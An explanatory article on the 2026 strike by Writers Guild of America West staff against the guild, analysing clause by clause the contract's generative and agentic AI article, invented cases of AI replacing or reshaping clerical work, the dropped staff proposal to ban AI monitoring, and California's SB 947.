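# The 2026 Writers Guild of America West staff strike and its AI protections

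## The guild, its staff union and the strike in outline

The 2026 Writers Guild of America West staff strike was a labor dispute in Los Angeles between a screenwriters' union and its own employees. About 115 employees of the Writers Guild of America West (WGAW, or the guild) walked out on 17 February 2026 and stayed out until May, when they ratified their first contract. Their demands covered pay, layoffs, promotion, discipline and protection from artificial intelligence (AI). The guild itself had struck against the Hollywood studios for 148 days in 2023, with limits on AI among its main demands.

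### How a union comes to be an employer

WGAW's members are screenwriters, and their dues pay staff to do most of the guild's work, such as answering phones, reading contracts and pursuing companies that break them. The National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on unions in private workplaces, treats a labor organization as an employer when it acts as one, so a union's employees may form their own union. Such staff unions are common in Hollywood. Staff at the guild's sister union, Writers Guild of America East (WGAE), belong to the United Steelworkers, according to *Writers Guild Voluntarily Recognizes Staff Union*, an article on the entertainment news site TheWrap. Staff at the performers' unions SAG-AFTRA and Actors' Equity are also unionized.

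Much of the guild's work for writers is based on the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), a collective bargaining agreement. Such a contract between a union and one or more employers sets pay and conditions for everyone in the jobs it covers. WGAW and WGAE negotiate the MBA together with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. Talks normally take place every three years, but the contract that writers ratified in 2026 runs for four, as TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026) reported. Between negotiations, the guild enforces the agreement. It also decides who receives writing credit on a film or program and collects residuals, the payments due to writers when a company reuses their work. WGAW's *Guide to the Guild* also lists a registry that takes in more than 50,000 scripts and other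 pieces of writing a year.

Writers serve unpaid on the guild's board and set its priorities, but under the guild's constitution the executive director, Ellen Stutzman, manages the staff. In an online guide to the staff negotiations, the guild told members that the board had no role in bargaining with the staff union, though Stutzman kept it informed (WGAW, 2026). The staff were therefore bargaining with the guild's senior managers, not the writers they serve.

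Guild employees call their organization the Writers Guild Staff Union (WGSU, or the staff union). It belongs to the Pacific Northwest Staff Union (PNWSU), which represents people who work for unions and non-profits and is the legal party to the contract. PNWSU has no paid staff. Its president, Brandon Tippy, works for a local of the Service Employees International Union in Washington state. He served as chief negotiator, with 27 guild employees on the bargaining committee. The signature page that PNWSU (2026) drafted in March has one line for the guild, in Stutzman's name. For the union, it has lines for Tippy and two co-chairs, Dylan Holmes and Missy Brown, and a bracketed reminder to add the rest of the bargaining team.

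The contract covers a bargaining unit, the group of jobs for which a union negotiates, of about 115 of the guild's roughly 160 employees (Mahoning Matters put the figure at 116 in May). The unit excludes managers, supervisors, temporary workers, guards and confidential employees, which in US labor law roughly means people who assist management with labor relations. During the strike, the guild relied on the 50 or so employees outside the unit to keep it running, including in its talks with the studios.

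### The work the staff do

Two weeks before the strike, on 2 February 2026, WGAW (2026) proposed a full draft contract with a list of the unit's jobs in Appendix A. The list has 66 titles for about 115 people, so many titles can have only one or two holders. Sorted by kind of work, a selection looks like this:

| Work | Titles in Appendix A | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals | Residuals Intake Coordinators, Residuals Processing Assistants, Residuals Claims Representatives | Checking what companies paid for reuse against what they owed |
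| Credits | Credits Assistants, Credits Project Coordinators, Credits Arbitration Counsels | Settling who receives writing credit |
| Contract enforcement | Contracts Business Reps, Enforcement Specialists, Signatories Coordinator IIs | Signing companies to the guild's contracts and pursuing breaches |
| Legal work | Counsels, Legal Assistants, Legal Residuals Coordinators | Handling claims that the other departments could not resolve |
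| Organizing, communications, research | Representative/Organizers, Communications Specialists, Research & Policy Analysts | Keeping members informed and organized, studying the industry |
| IT and data | Software Engineers, Senior Database Administrators, Help Desk Supports | Maintaining the guild's systems and records |
| Finance and operations | Payroll Accountants, Operations Coordinator IIs, Assistant Theater Managers | Running the accounts, the offices and the guild's theater |

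Eight of the 66 titles contain the word "residuals", and a residuals claim gives a fair idea of the daily work. A writer or an agent asks about a payment that is missing or looks too small. According to WGAW's job description *Residuals Coordinator* (2021), a coordinator receives the inquiry, gathers records from inside and outside the guild and opens a case file. The coordinator reviews the documents, works out whether the company complied, and draws up a schedule of the residuals and interest owed. The governing contract may be any Basic Agreement from 1953 to the present. Claims that go further reach the legal department, where another coordinator assists the attorneys, according to WGAW's *Legal Residuals Coordinator* (2024).

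Some posts involve even more paperwork. A company must sign the guild's contract before it can hire a writer on guild terms, and WGAW's *Signatories Coordinator* (2025) advertises a job in the department that handles this. The coordinator checks applications for errors, enters data, updates company records, scans documents and reads writers' contracts to find terms below the minimum. WGAW's *Agency Coordinator*, posted after the strike, lists duties that include reviewing deal memos (short summaries of a writer's terms) and entering metadata about them in a database. WGAW's *Coordinator I* describes a junior post in foreign levies, which are sums that bodies abroad collect for writers. The work involves researching undistributed money to find its lawful recipients.

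Current AI systems can do much of this work. The guild's February draft distinguishes generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which learns patterns from data and uses them to produce content, including text, from agentic AI, which mimics human decision-making to solve problems and acts independently of a person. In a residuals department, a generative system might draft a memo summarizing a claim, while an agentic one might check a studio's payment reports, identify underpayments and write to the company. The jobs closest to pure processing are also among the lowest paid. The guild's proposed pay table sets its lowest annual minimum, $57,000, for processing assistants and residuals intake coordinators, compared with $106,400 for counsel.

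It is reasonable to infer from their job descriptions that these staff worried about being replaced by AI. However, the employees quoted in TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staffers Take to the Picket Lines* (2026) talked about pay, discipline and the conduct of the talks, and none of them mentioned AI as a threat to their own work. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the staff union, which counted protection of jobs from replacement by AI among its gains when it announced a settlement in May, as TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staff Union Reaches Tentative Agreement With WGA* (2026) reported. Staff also worried that the guild might use AI software to watch them and measure their performance, which TheWrap's *WGA Members Throw Support Behind Striking Guild Staffers* (2026) listed among the issues in February.

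The staff's exposure to AI is also easy to overstate. A contracts coordinator analyzes documents and calculates what a company owes a writer, but also investigates complaints, makes demands on companies and negotiates, according to WGAW's *Coordinator III* (2025). Even the agency coordinator, who does a lot of data entry, must be able "to work in an adversarial position with employers". Organizers and communications staff do other kinds of work, such as helping to train the writers who volunteered as strike captains in 2023. Appendix A lists titles without headcounts, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the 115 spend most of their day on processing. The guild stated in the February draft that it had no present intent to use generative or agentic AI.

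### Recognition, and why a first contract is slow

On 22 April 2025 the staff publicly demanded that the guild recognize PNWSU as their representative. They told management that they wanted a workplace where "our jobs are protected by a collective bargaining agreement", according to a Hollywood Reporter story whose opening was reposted on a forum in *Writers Guild West Staffers Launch Their Own Unionization Drive* (Omaha Steve, 2025). The guild agreed the same day to a card check, in which a neutral person verifies that a majority of employees have signed cards in favor of the union, without a government-run election. TheWrap reported that 81% of the staff had signed by the time the count started. The guild recognized the union on 29 April.

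Bargaining began more than four months later. By the guild's account, PNWSU first asked for dates on 23 July, hoping to start by the end of August. The guild offered 21 dates in August and September, and on 11 August PNWSU chose 9 September. Kayley Nagle, a member of the staff's negotiating committee, then thought a deal would take less than two months.

WGAW explained the delay to its members by comparing the staff contract with the MBA. The MBA has grown over 90 years to some 700 pages, so writers and studios negotiate only a limited set of changes to it. In a first contract, the parties must agree on every clause, even the uncontroversial ones, and make sure they understand each one the same way. The guild's February draft has 33 articles, two appendices and two side letters (supplementary agreements, here on immigration and remote work). Notes in the draft give dates for some of the agreed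 language. The two sides settled the preamble on 4 October, the collection of union dues on 20 October, and the creation of a Labor-Management Committee on 29 October. The committee would be a standing body of both sides that meets every quarter to discuss workplace problems.

Nagle gave a different explanation, telling TheWrap that the staff would spend five hours on a full response and the guild's negotiators would return ten minutes later with few changes or none. The staff union called this surface bargaining, which means negotiating without intending to reach agreement. The guild denied it and pointed to the 19 sessions it had attended by the time the strike began. The two explanations can both be true. The lack of an earlier contract is a good reason for talks to run past the autumn, but it has little bearing on how willing either side was to compromise on the clauses under discussion.

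Because the staff had no earlier contract, they were also free to strike whenever they chose. Most union contracts include a promise not to strike while the contract is in force, and the expiry date gives both sides a deadline.

### The strike in outline

- **22 April 2025:** Staff demand recognition of PNWSU.
- **29 April 2025:** The guild recognizes it after the card check.
- **9 September 2025:** Bargaining begins.
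- **29 January 2026:** The staff union announces a vote to authorize a strike.
- **17 February 2026:** The strike begins at noon.
- **11 March 2026:** The guild improves its offer; the staff union rejects it.
- **16 March 2026:** The guild opens MBA talks with the AMPTP.
- **28 April 2026:** WGAW (2026) declares its offer last, best and final.
- **8 May 2026:** The two sides reach a tentative agreement.
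- **May 2026:** Staff ratify the contract and the strike ends.

Some accounts place the strike in March, probably because staff picketed the building where the guild was meeting the AMPTP when the studio talks opened. The strike was already in its fifth week, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staffers Picket Union's First Day of Contract Negotiations* (2026). The staff contract has since taken effect, and WGAW's recent job advertisement, *Residuals Business Representative*, describes the post as falling under the guild's agreement with the staff union.

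AI was one of several demands throughout. In January, 100 members took part in the strike vote, and the union reported 82% in favor. TheWrap's *WGA West Staff Authorizes Strike Against Union Management* listed AI protections beside pay increases and procedures for discipline and grievances, and its *WGA West Staff Goes on Strike Against Union Management* gave much the same list in February. In the Los Angeles Times, Davies (2026) put AI first in *Weeks before studio negotiations, the Writers Guild of America's staff union goes on strike*. But when asked on the picket line what had caused the walkout, the union's negotiators named no single contract term and blamed the guild's way of bargaining. Formally, they were striking over alleged unfair labor practices, meaning conduct that labor law forbids, and their complaints included the dismissal of union supporters. The last of the eight gains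 the staff union listed in May covers AI, along with replacement by temporary employees and contractors.

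## The artificial intelligence article, clause by clause

The AI protection that the staff union counted among its gains in May comes from a single article of about 300 words. In WGAW's February draft, this is Article 32, "Generative Artificial Intelligence", which has seven paragraphs, A to G. Paragraphs C and D give the staff union discussion, notice and training. Only paragraph E protects jobs directly, and it applies only to technology that fits the definitions in paragraph A.

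### How the two sides agreed on the wording

The guild had offered the main terms by January. In a summary of the talks as of 17 January, WGAW told its members that it did not intend to use generative AI, would bargain over any future use, would pay for training and would not let anyone lose a job because of AI. By the guild's account, the staff union agreed in concept but also wanted limits on AI monitoring of employees. WGAW described the AI talks in much the same terms on 11 March, so little had changed on AI after three weeks of striking.

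The staff union then accepted the article. *PNWSU/WGSU Bargaining Proposals* (Tippy, Holmes and Brown, 2026) sets out the union's full counterproposal, dated 26 March. The union published it with an open letter, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staff Union Delivers ‘Strike-Ending’ Contract Proposal to WGA West* (2026). The AI article is number 31 because the union had merged two earlier articles, but its seven paragraphs match the guild's word for word and do not include the limits on monitoring.

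A note above the article reads "PNWSU TA 3/X/2026". TA stands for tentative agreement, meaning the union accepts a clause provided the two sides settle the rest of the contract. Nobody replaced the X with a day, but the guild's summary of 11 March still listed the article as open, so the union probably accepted it between then and 26 March. On 28 April WGAW told members that the staff union had accepted its AI proposal.

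The staff stayed on strike for about six weeks after settling the AI article. In their covering letter, Tippy and colleagues listed four core issues members were still picketing over: transfers and promotions, layoffs, the no-strike clause and the pay scale.

Neither side appears to have published the contract that staff ratified in May, so the final AI wording is unconfirmed. The drafted wording probably survived, because both sides had accepted it and the one late change that TheWrap specified concerned seniority in layoffs. However, the staff union's list of gains describes the term as protection of positions "from replacement by AI". Neither draft's AI article uses the word "replacement", and the guild's promise in both is about a reduction in positions. The union was most likely paraphrasing, but a late addition is possible.

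### Promises and statements of intent

| Paragraph | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|
| A | Definitions of generative and agentic AI, with exclusions | Sets the reach of the other six |
| B | The guild has no present intent to use either kind of AI, or to use it in a way that reduces unit positions | Statement of intent |
| C | The guild will engage the staff union about potential uses through the Labor-Management Committee | Promise to talk |
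| D | 60 days' notice and compliance with any legal duty to bargain, where AI use affects a mandatory subject; paid training | Promise with conditions |
| E | AI use may not result in a reduction in unit positions | Promise without conditions |
| F | Data must comply with privacy law, and nobody may use it to undermine bargaining rights | Promise, partly a restatement of existing law |
| G | The staff union may take violations to arbitration | Enforcement |

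Paragraph B gives the staff little to enforce, because it states only what the guild intends on the day it signs. If the guild signed in May and decided in June to buy an AI system, it would not have violated paragraph B. The staff union could complain only if it found evidence that the guild already had such a plan when it signed. For job protection, the staff would rely on paragraph E, which covers the same subject as the second half of paragraph B but without the word "intent".

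Paragraph C is binding, but it only requires the guild to talk. The committee has up to five members from the staff union and three from the guild, and whoever calls a meeting must circulate a written agenda a week ahead. The committee can discuss problems and try to resolve them, but it cannot make decisions. The guild does not have to share information about a system it is considering or wait for the committee to finish. The staff union does gain a chance to be heard early, because "potential uses" must include ideas that the guild has not yet settled on, whereas the notice in paragraph D comes only once the guild intends to act.

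In paragraph E, the guild promises that its use of AI "shall not result in a reduction in bargaining unit positions". The promise has no exception for cost or operational need and lasts for the life of the contract, which would run to July 2028 under the guild's draft. The guild used nearly the same phrase in Article 11 for temporary workers, interns, contractors, consultants and subcontracting. The draft therefore treats AI as another way of having the unit's work done outside it.

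The guild must tell the staff union in writing when it gives unit work to a temporary worker and, on request, must report every six months on each temp's hours, job title and main tasks. The AI article has no such reporting duty. This is a weakness, because colleagues can see a temp at a desk, but managers may be the only ones who can see how much of a department's work software has taken over.

Paragraph E also protects only positions, so an employee's duties, workload and promotion prospects could change even if the number of positions stayed the same.

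In the first part of paragraph F, the guild agrees to obey privacy law. It must do so anyway, so this part mainly gives the staff union another way to enforce that law. In the second part, the guild agrees that nobody will use data from AI systems to undermine collective bargaining rights. The staff union could invoke this if, for example, the guild used a language model to search staff messages for union supporters. US labor law already forbids much of this conduct.

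### Which technology counts

The definitions in paragraph A cover most of the AI that could take over clerical work in 2026. An agent that waits for a person to approve each letter might not count as agentic AI, because the definition requires it to act "independently of a human". But if it drafts the letter, it counts as generative AI because it produces written content. Systems that only sort or score are harder to classify. A program that flags residuals payments as probably too low writes nothing and takes no action, so it may fit neither definition.

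Paragraph A then excludes two groups of technology. The guild doesn't have to give 60 days' notice or provide training for anything in them, and paragraph E doesn't apply. Without these exclusions, the guild might have to give the staff union 60 days' notice before updating a spam filter. But both are worded so loosely that either could cover much more than software of that kind.

One exclusion covers "traditional AI" technologies "and those programmed to perform operational and analytical functions". The draft does not define traditional AI. The phrase comes from the guild's 2023 contract with the studios, where it exempted visual effects software, among other things, from the rules on machine-written scripts. It fits an office less well, because nearly all the guild staff's work is operational or analytical.

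On a broad reading, the word "those" refers to any technology. A language model that the guild set up to check residuals would then fall outside the article, because checking residuals is an analytical function. On a narrow reading, the whole phrase describes older software, in which a programmer writes the rules, rather than generative systems that learn patterns from data. The guild could answer that somebody programs every AI agent in some sense, by writing its instructions and connecting it to a database.

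The narrow reading is still better because arbitrators generally avoid interpretations that make part of a contract pointless. Almost any agent in an office performs operational functions, so the broad reading would leave hardly anything for the definition of agentic AI to cover.

The other exclusion is for "any technology or substantially similar technology currently used by Employer". The draft does not list the technology the guild uses. In its online guide to the negotiations, WGAW discussed tracking calls, emails, attendance and documents reviewed, and safeguards against misuse of confidential information or funds. It told members that it already used technology for some of these functions, but named no products. In a dispute, the guild would hold most of the evidence about what it used and when it started.

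"Currently" could mean the day the contract took effect or the day a dispute arises. The later date makes little sense, since the guild could then introduce a tool without notice and treat it as excluded because it was already in use. "Substantially similar" is harder to interpret, because two programs can come from the same supplier and do the same task by quite different methods, and the draft does not specify whether supplier, task or method determines similarity.

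The exclusion for current technology also weakens the guild's assurance in paragraph B. If some departments were already using a chatbot when the guild signed, that chatbot would not count as generative AI under the contract. The guild could still truthfully state that it had no present intent to use generative AI, so the statement is poor evidence of what software is on staff computers.

### "Any bargaining obligation"

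Paragraph D applies when the guild intends to use AI in a way that "will have an impact on a mandatory subject of bargaining", meaning a matter such as wages, hours or working conditions that US law requires both sides to negotiate. The guild must then give at least 60 days' notice and "comply with any bargaining obligation under the National Labor Relations Act". The paragraph does not commit the guild to bargain where the Act does not require it.

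The guild left this condition out of its January, March and April summaries for members. WGAW wrote in April that if it ever used generative AI, it "will bargain over such use with the staff union". WGAW came closer to the contract in its online guide, where it promised to bargain over "the decision and effects" of AI use "as required under" the Act.

It matters whether the parties bargain over the decision to adopt a system or take adoption as given and bargain only over its effects, such as training, workload and reassignment. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons, though it must bargain over the effects. The Court expressly left automation for later cases.

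The staff union could reasonably argue that the law requires bargaining over the decision as well. In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), the Court held that a company must bargain before it replaces its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees doing the same work. An AI agent that takes over a coordinator's files looks fairly similar. The guild could reply that buying new technology is a choice about how to run the organization, which is for management to make.

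If the guild's lawyers are right that only the system's effects are open to bargaining, the summaries' version would still require the guild to negotiate over whether to use the system. Under paragraph D, the guild could give 60 days' notice, bargain over training and workload, and go ahead. Neither version gives the staff union a veto. Even where the law requires bargaining over the decision, the employer must bargain in good faith but doesn't have to reach an agreement, and after a genuine deadlock it can usually put its proposal into effect.

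Other parts of the draft suggest that the guild worded paragraph D carefully. Article 14 gives the staff union an opportunity to bargain over the effects of an involuntary transfer, and Article 27 does the same for layoffs, with 30 days' notice. Neither opportunity depends on what the Act requires. An arbitrator comparing the three articles could reasonably conclude that the guild knew how to promise bargaining outright and did not do so for AI.

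The staff union might cite the guild's own summaries in response, but under Article 8 the written contract supersedes any earlier understanding on the matters it covers. Arbitrators also tend to consider outside documents only when the contract's text is unclear.

In November 2025, the two sides had already agreed on a provision in Article 8 for any change to a mandatory subject that the contract does not cover. It requires the guild to give ten workdays' notice and comply with any bargaining obligation under the Act. Paragraph D uses the same words for the bargaining obligation, so the main additions for AI are 60 days' notice instead of about two weeks, and the right to training. Sixty days is enough time to request information, consult members and prepare proposals, which matters to a union with no paid staff.

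The summaries are looser than the contract on two other points. WGAW described paid training for "any affected employees", but paragraph D provides it only for employees who must use the AI. An employee whose work is taken over by the system, but who never uses it, is not entitled to retraining. The summary also included a promise of no "job loss", while paragraph E refers to positions. The contract may be stronger here, because the guild can lose a position when someone resigns without anyone losing a job.

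### How a dispute would reach an arbitrator

Under paragraph G, the staff union can take any violation of the AI article through the contract's grievance procedure to arbitration, where a neutral person issues a binding decision. In WGAW's February draft, the union must file a written grievance within 15 business days of learning the facts, and no later than 12 months after they occurred. The executive director or a deputy meets with the union and replies. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the union has ten business days to demand arbitration. The two sides then choose from a list of nine arbitrators, striking names in turn if they can't agree, and split the fee.

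Paragraph D is cautiously worded, but it has some practical value. Without it, the staff union would have to take a refusal to bargain to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act. Because the guild also promises in the contract to comply with the Act, the union can ask an arbitrator to rule on the same question.

The guild's draft includes an unusual rule that the arbitrator's award may not alter "any Guild policy". If the guild had set out its use of AI in a formal policy, it might argue that an arbitrator could find a violation but could not order the guild to change the policy. In March, Tippy and colleagues did not accept that rule and proposed the more common one, that an arbitrator may not add to, subtract from or modify the contract. In April, the guild reported that the staff union had accepted its arbitration terms "with some exceptions", without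 naming them.

The three cases below are invented. They use job titles from the guild's draft, but nothing suggests that the guild plans any of these systems.

### Invented case: a residuals agent and an unfilled vacancy

The guild licenses an AI agent that reads the studios' payment reports, finds underpayments, calculates interest and sends the first claim letter. Some months later, one of the guild's five residuals claims representatives resigns. The guild does not advertise the job, and the other four handle the work with the agent's help.

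Paragraph E is the main one here. The guild would probably first argue under paragraph A that the agent performs "operational and analytical functions" and so falls outside the article. For the reasons above, that argument should fail. The staff union could also claim under paragraph D if the guild had not given 60 days' notice before switching the agent on, since the agent was likely to change the representatives' workload.

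The arbitrator would then have to decide whether a position still exists once its holder has left. The guild's own draft supports the staff's view that it does. Article 13 covers posting "vacant job positions" and Article 27 covers filling "vacant positions", so a position can evidently be empty. The guild would point out that no clause requires it to fill a vacancy, and that under Article 7 it keeps every management power the contract does not expressly modify. But paragraph E is itself an express limit on management, and it would mean little if the guild could shrink the unit by using AI in place of each employee who resigned.

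Cause would be harder to prove, because the reduction has to "result" from the AI and the guild might blame lower dues income or a fall in production. An arbitrator would want to know whether the guild would have filled the job without the agent. Useful evidence would include the number of open claims, how quickly the guild filled earlier vacancies in the department, and what managers wrote when they asked for money to buy the system. In a dispute over what a contract means, the union normally has the burden of proof, and most of this evidence would be in the guild's files.

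The arbitrator would also have to decide whether "bargaining unit positions" refers to the total or to each particular post. If the guild hired an extra organizer in the same month, the total would be no smaller. The draft contains no starting figure for either.

Finally, the deadlines could defeat a good claim. When a vacancy goes unfilled, the reduction has no obvious date. If the guild kept describing the job as under review, it could later argue that the 12 months had begun with the resignation. The staff union had foreseen something like this. According to WGAW, as of 11 March the union was refusing any time limit for "continuing violations", but its draft of 26 March marks the paragraph with the 12-month limit as agreed.

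### Invented case: a chatbot for members' questions

The guild puts a chatbot on its website to answer writers' questions about dues, membership and deadlines. The guild keeps all its member support coordinators, who used to answer these questions themselves but now review the chatbot's transcripts, correct its errors and deal with angry or confused writers.

A chatbot that writes answers is plainly generative AI, so it should fall under the definitions unless the guild had a similar chatbot before the contract. Paragraph E doesn't help the coordinators, because the number of positions has not changed, so their claim would have to rest on paragraph D.

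The arbitrator would ask whether the chatbot affects a mandatory subject. Workload, hours and the standards by which managers judge employees count as working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board looks for a change that is "material, substantial and significant". The change in the coordinators' work probably qualifies, because they have gone from answering simple questions to handling only difficult ones, perhaps with a daily quota of transcripts. If the guild gave no notice, it has broken paragraph D, and the arbitrator could order it to give notice and bargain at least over the effects.

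The guild owes paid training during work hours to coordinators who have to work in the chatbot's review screen, because they are required to use the system. A colleague who only answers the phone when the chatbot fails may not be using it in the sense of paragraph D, even though the job has changed just as much.

Another staff union proposal would have fitted this case better. It would have required the guild to get the union's consent before changing any job description during the contract. In its April summary, the guild objected that this would prevent it from adjusting duties to serve writers.

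### Invented case: an AI feature in existing software

The guild has used the same document management program for years. The supplier releases an update with an assistant that summarizes writers' contracts and drafts letters to companies. The guild's IT department installs the update, and a manager tells the contracts business representatives to use the assistant for all first drafts.

This case depends on the exclusion for technology that the guild currently uses. The guild would argue that the program is the same one it had before the contract, from the same supplier and under the same license. The staff union would compare features. The assistant learned from data and produces text, which matches the definition of generative AI, while the old program could only store and search files. The union would argue that a shared menu doesn't make the two substantially similar.

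The comparison by feature is more convincing, because software companies now deliver much AI through updates to products that offices already own. If the product's name decided the matter, the guild could acquire most of the tools listed in paragraph A without the article applying. The staff union would be in a weaker position if the program already had a basic drafting assistant when the contract took effect and the update made it far more capable. The guild could then argue with some force that the new assistant was substantially similar to the old one, even if it did ten times as much of the work.

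It is also unclear when the guild "intends to use" AI. An automatic update that nobody at the guild requested may not show intent, but the manager's instruction does. The guild should therefore have given notice 60 days before the instruction, and it would also owe the representatives paid training.

If the arbitrator ruled that the exclusion applied, the staff union would lose the longer notice, the training and the protection of positions in paragraph E. It could still rely on Article 8, which would require the guild to give ten workdays' notice of any change to a mandatory subject, such as new productivity targets based on the assistant's speed, and to bargain as far as the Act requires.

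## The dispute over using AI to monitor staff

The AI article that both sides accepted in March puts no limit on using AI to watch employees or judge their work. The staff union had proposed such a limit, which was the only part of its AI proposal that the guild objected to in its summaries.

### How the ban appeared and disappeared

Neither side appears to have published the staff union's proposed clause. The fullest record of it is in the guild's summaries of the talks, in which management described the union's proposal to guild members.

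| Date in 2026 | Source | AI for evaluating staff | AI for guarding confidential information and funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | WGAW | The union's wording "could prohibit" it for productivity, accuracy of work and attendance | The wording could prohibit this too |
| 11 March | WGAW | The wording "prohibits" it for the same three purposes | Prohibited if it is "individualized employee surveillance" |
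| 26 March | Tippy and colleagues | No ban | No ban |
| 28 April | WGAW | The staff union has accepted the guild's AI proposal | The same |

The guild quoted only one phrase from the monitoring clause, "individualized employee surveillance." In January, it had described the security part of the ban without limiting it to individualized surveillance. The staff union may have narrowed its proposal between January and March, since it was cutting other demands in those weeks. It lowered its request from 20 paid holidays to 18, for example, and a $900 yearly wellness payment dropped off the guild's list. But the guild may just have described the clause more carefully in March. Its online guide, updated after the March session, still left the limit out.

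Tippy and colleagues dropped the ban in the two weeks after 11 March. In the draft of 26 March, they also withdrew several other proposals, including minimum pay for call-outs and health coverage after a layoff. Only the title of one withdrawn section remains, "Workload Boundaries and Evaluation Protocols", but it suggests that staff had also wanted limits on how managers measured their work.

The staff union does not seem to have publicly explained why it gave up the ban. It was most likely dropping secondary demands to concentrate on its four core issues. It had also secured a partial substitute in December, when the two sides agreed that the guild could discipline employees only for just cause, meaning a fair and provable reason. That rule limits discipline, the most serious use the guild could make of monitoring results, but not monitoring itself.

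### What the staff said they wanted

Reporters covered the demand but little of the reasoning behind it. The staff TheWrap quoted in February did not describe any monitoring software at the guild or say that it had harmed anyone.

The staff union accused the guild in a comparison chart of refusing to bargain over an AI provision, according to The A.V. Club's *WGA West staff strikes as talks with guild leadership fall apart*. The provision would have required the guild to bargain over the decision before using AI, "even if it's used to surveil, hire, or discipline employees".

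According to the guild's summaries, the staff union wanted to forbid certain uses of AI, but according to the chart, it wanted a say before the guild adopted any AI. The union may well have proposed both, with a ban on monitoring and a duty to bargain over everything else. The chart also mentions hiring and discipline, while the guild wrote only about measuring work and protecting information. A writer who read only the guild's summary could easily have concluded that the staff objected to attendance records.

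The demand also fits the staff's wider complaint about one-sided control. "They want to retain complete control," Dylan Holmes told TheWrap about pay, hiring and promotions. The staff union separately accused managers of watching employees for union activity. Its public statement did not mention AI, but staff who believed the accusation had reason to distrust new monitoring tools.

### The guild's objection

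WGAW warned in January that the staff union's wording "could have unintended consequences", because it might cover any technology that someone "could conceivably" describe as AI. In its online guide, WGAW raised this concern about technology for tracking calls, emails, documents and attendance, and for safeguarding data and money. WGAW said it already used technology for some of these purposes, and that this protected members' information and helped it manage a remote workforce.

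The objection to the ban is strongest on security. Guild staff handle writers' contracts, unproduced scripts and residuals payments. Security software often uses machine learning to detect unusual behavior, such as one account copying thousands of files at night. An alert has to identify the account to be useful, and doing so is arguably individualized surveillance. Even the version of the ban that the guild described in March could therefore have covered ordinary security software.

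The objection is weaker for calls and attendance. Phone systems can count calls and door readers can log arrivals without AI, so a ban on AI would not normally affect them. Hourly staff also need time records to claim overtime, and the staff union had agreed to rules on making up lost time that vary depending on whether it is more or less than 15 minutes. The union probably did not mean to outlaw the records those rules require.

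The guild's AI article excludes technology the guild already used, and the two sides could have answered the guild's point about such technology by writing the same exclusion into the ban. The guild would then not have had to switch anything off, but staff would have had no protection from the tools most likely to be tracking them already.

One real disagreement remains. The guild complained in its guide that the ban could stop it from using AI "generally to assess employee work and workflow", which is very close to what the staff union wanted to stop.

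### What the accepted text leaves open

Paragraph F, the AI article's rule on data, covers only what generative or agentic AI collects or processes, and much monitoring software is neither.

Suppose the guild bought a program that counts the claims each residuals coordinator closes and predicts who will fall behind. It would probably fall outside the whole article under the definitions and exclusions in paragraph A, because it produces a score rather than written material and takes no action of its own. If the supplier then added a feature that writes a short assessment of each coordinator, the program would probably count as generative AI, and the guild would have to give 60 days' notice instead of ten workdays, even though little would have changed for the coordinators.

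Even where the article applies, the guild may use AI to judge employees. It could dismiss a coordinator because of a low score from an AI system and hire a replacement without breaking paragraph E, because no position would be lost.

The rest of the 26 March draft has no ban on monitoring either. Under Article 14, supervisors evaluate performance on "observed or reported behavior and/or other criteria", such as completed work and its quality. The article does not limit where the information comes from. Employees can attach a written response to an evaluation, and the staff union can file a grievance if the guild breaks the procedure, but not over the evaluation's content. This could matter a great deal in a layoff, because under the final offer that WGAW described in April, job performance would generally decide who stayed.

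Employees are better protected once the guild moves to discipline them. Before it dismisses someone for poor work, the guild must normally issue a performance improvement plan that identifies how the employee is falling short. If the evidence came from a monitoring tool, the plan would probably have to include it. The staff union could then challenge the tool's accuracy before an arbitrator, who might ask, for example, whether the program treated a difficult claim from 1985 the same as a simple one from last year.

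Article 8 preserves past practices that don't conflict with the contract. The guild could use this to defend the tracking it already does. But the article's rule on notice and bargaining also applies when the guild changes such a practice, so it could not start using a call counter to rank employees without following that rule.

### Monitoring law in California in 2026

During the strike, California had no general statute on using AI to monitor employees. In Merchant (2026), *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center said there were "literally no rules of the road" for employers' use of electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. This is a slight exaggeration, because California already required everyone on a confidential call to consent before anyone recorded it, and since October 2025 state civil rights regulations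 had covered discrimination by automated decision systems.

However, the state's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, applies to for-profit businesses. The guild is a non-profit, so it is probably exempt. Its promise in paragraph F to follow "applicable privacy laws" therefore protects its staff less than the same promise would protect employees of a film studio.

The legislature had tried to go further in 2025 with SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected in his veto message that the bill would impose notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The guild made much the same complaint about the staff union's ban.

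Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, on 2 February 2026, according to Crowell's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) explains that it required notice only after an employer had used AI to make or substantially assist a decision to discipline or dismiss someone. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), one of its sponsors. The staff had ratified their contract more than four months earlier.

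SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must review the result, and the worker is entitled to notice and access to data. According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version, the reviewer would look for other evidence to support the system's output, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the worker's own work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer couldn't corroborate the output, it could not use it against the worker. Workers could also request the most recent 12 months of their own data that the system had primarily used.

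SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). If the staff contract runs to July 2028, as the guild proposed, the two should overlap for 13 months. CDF Labor Law calls the law's definition of automated decision systems very broad, so the law may well cover scoring programs that fall outside the guild's AI article. But SB 947 regulates discipline and dismissal, so an employer can still use AI to measure productivity and consider the results in an ordinary evaluation.

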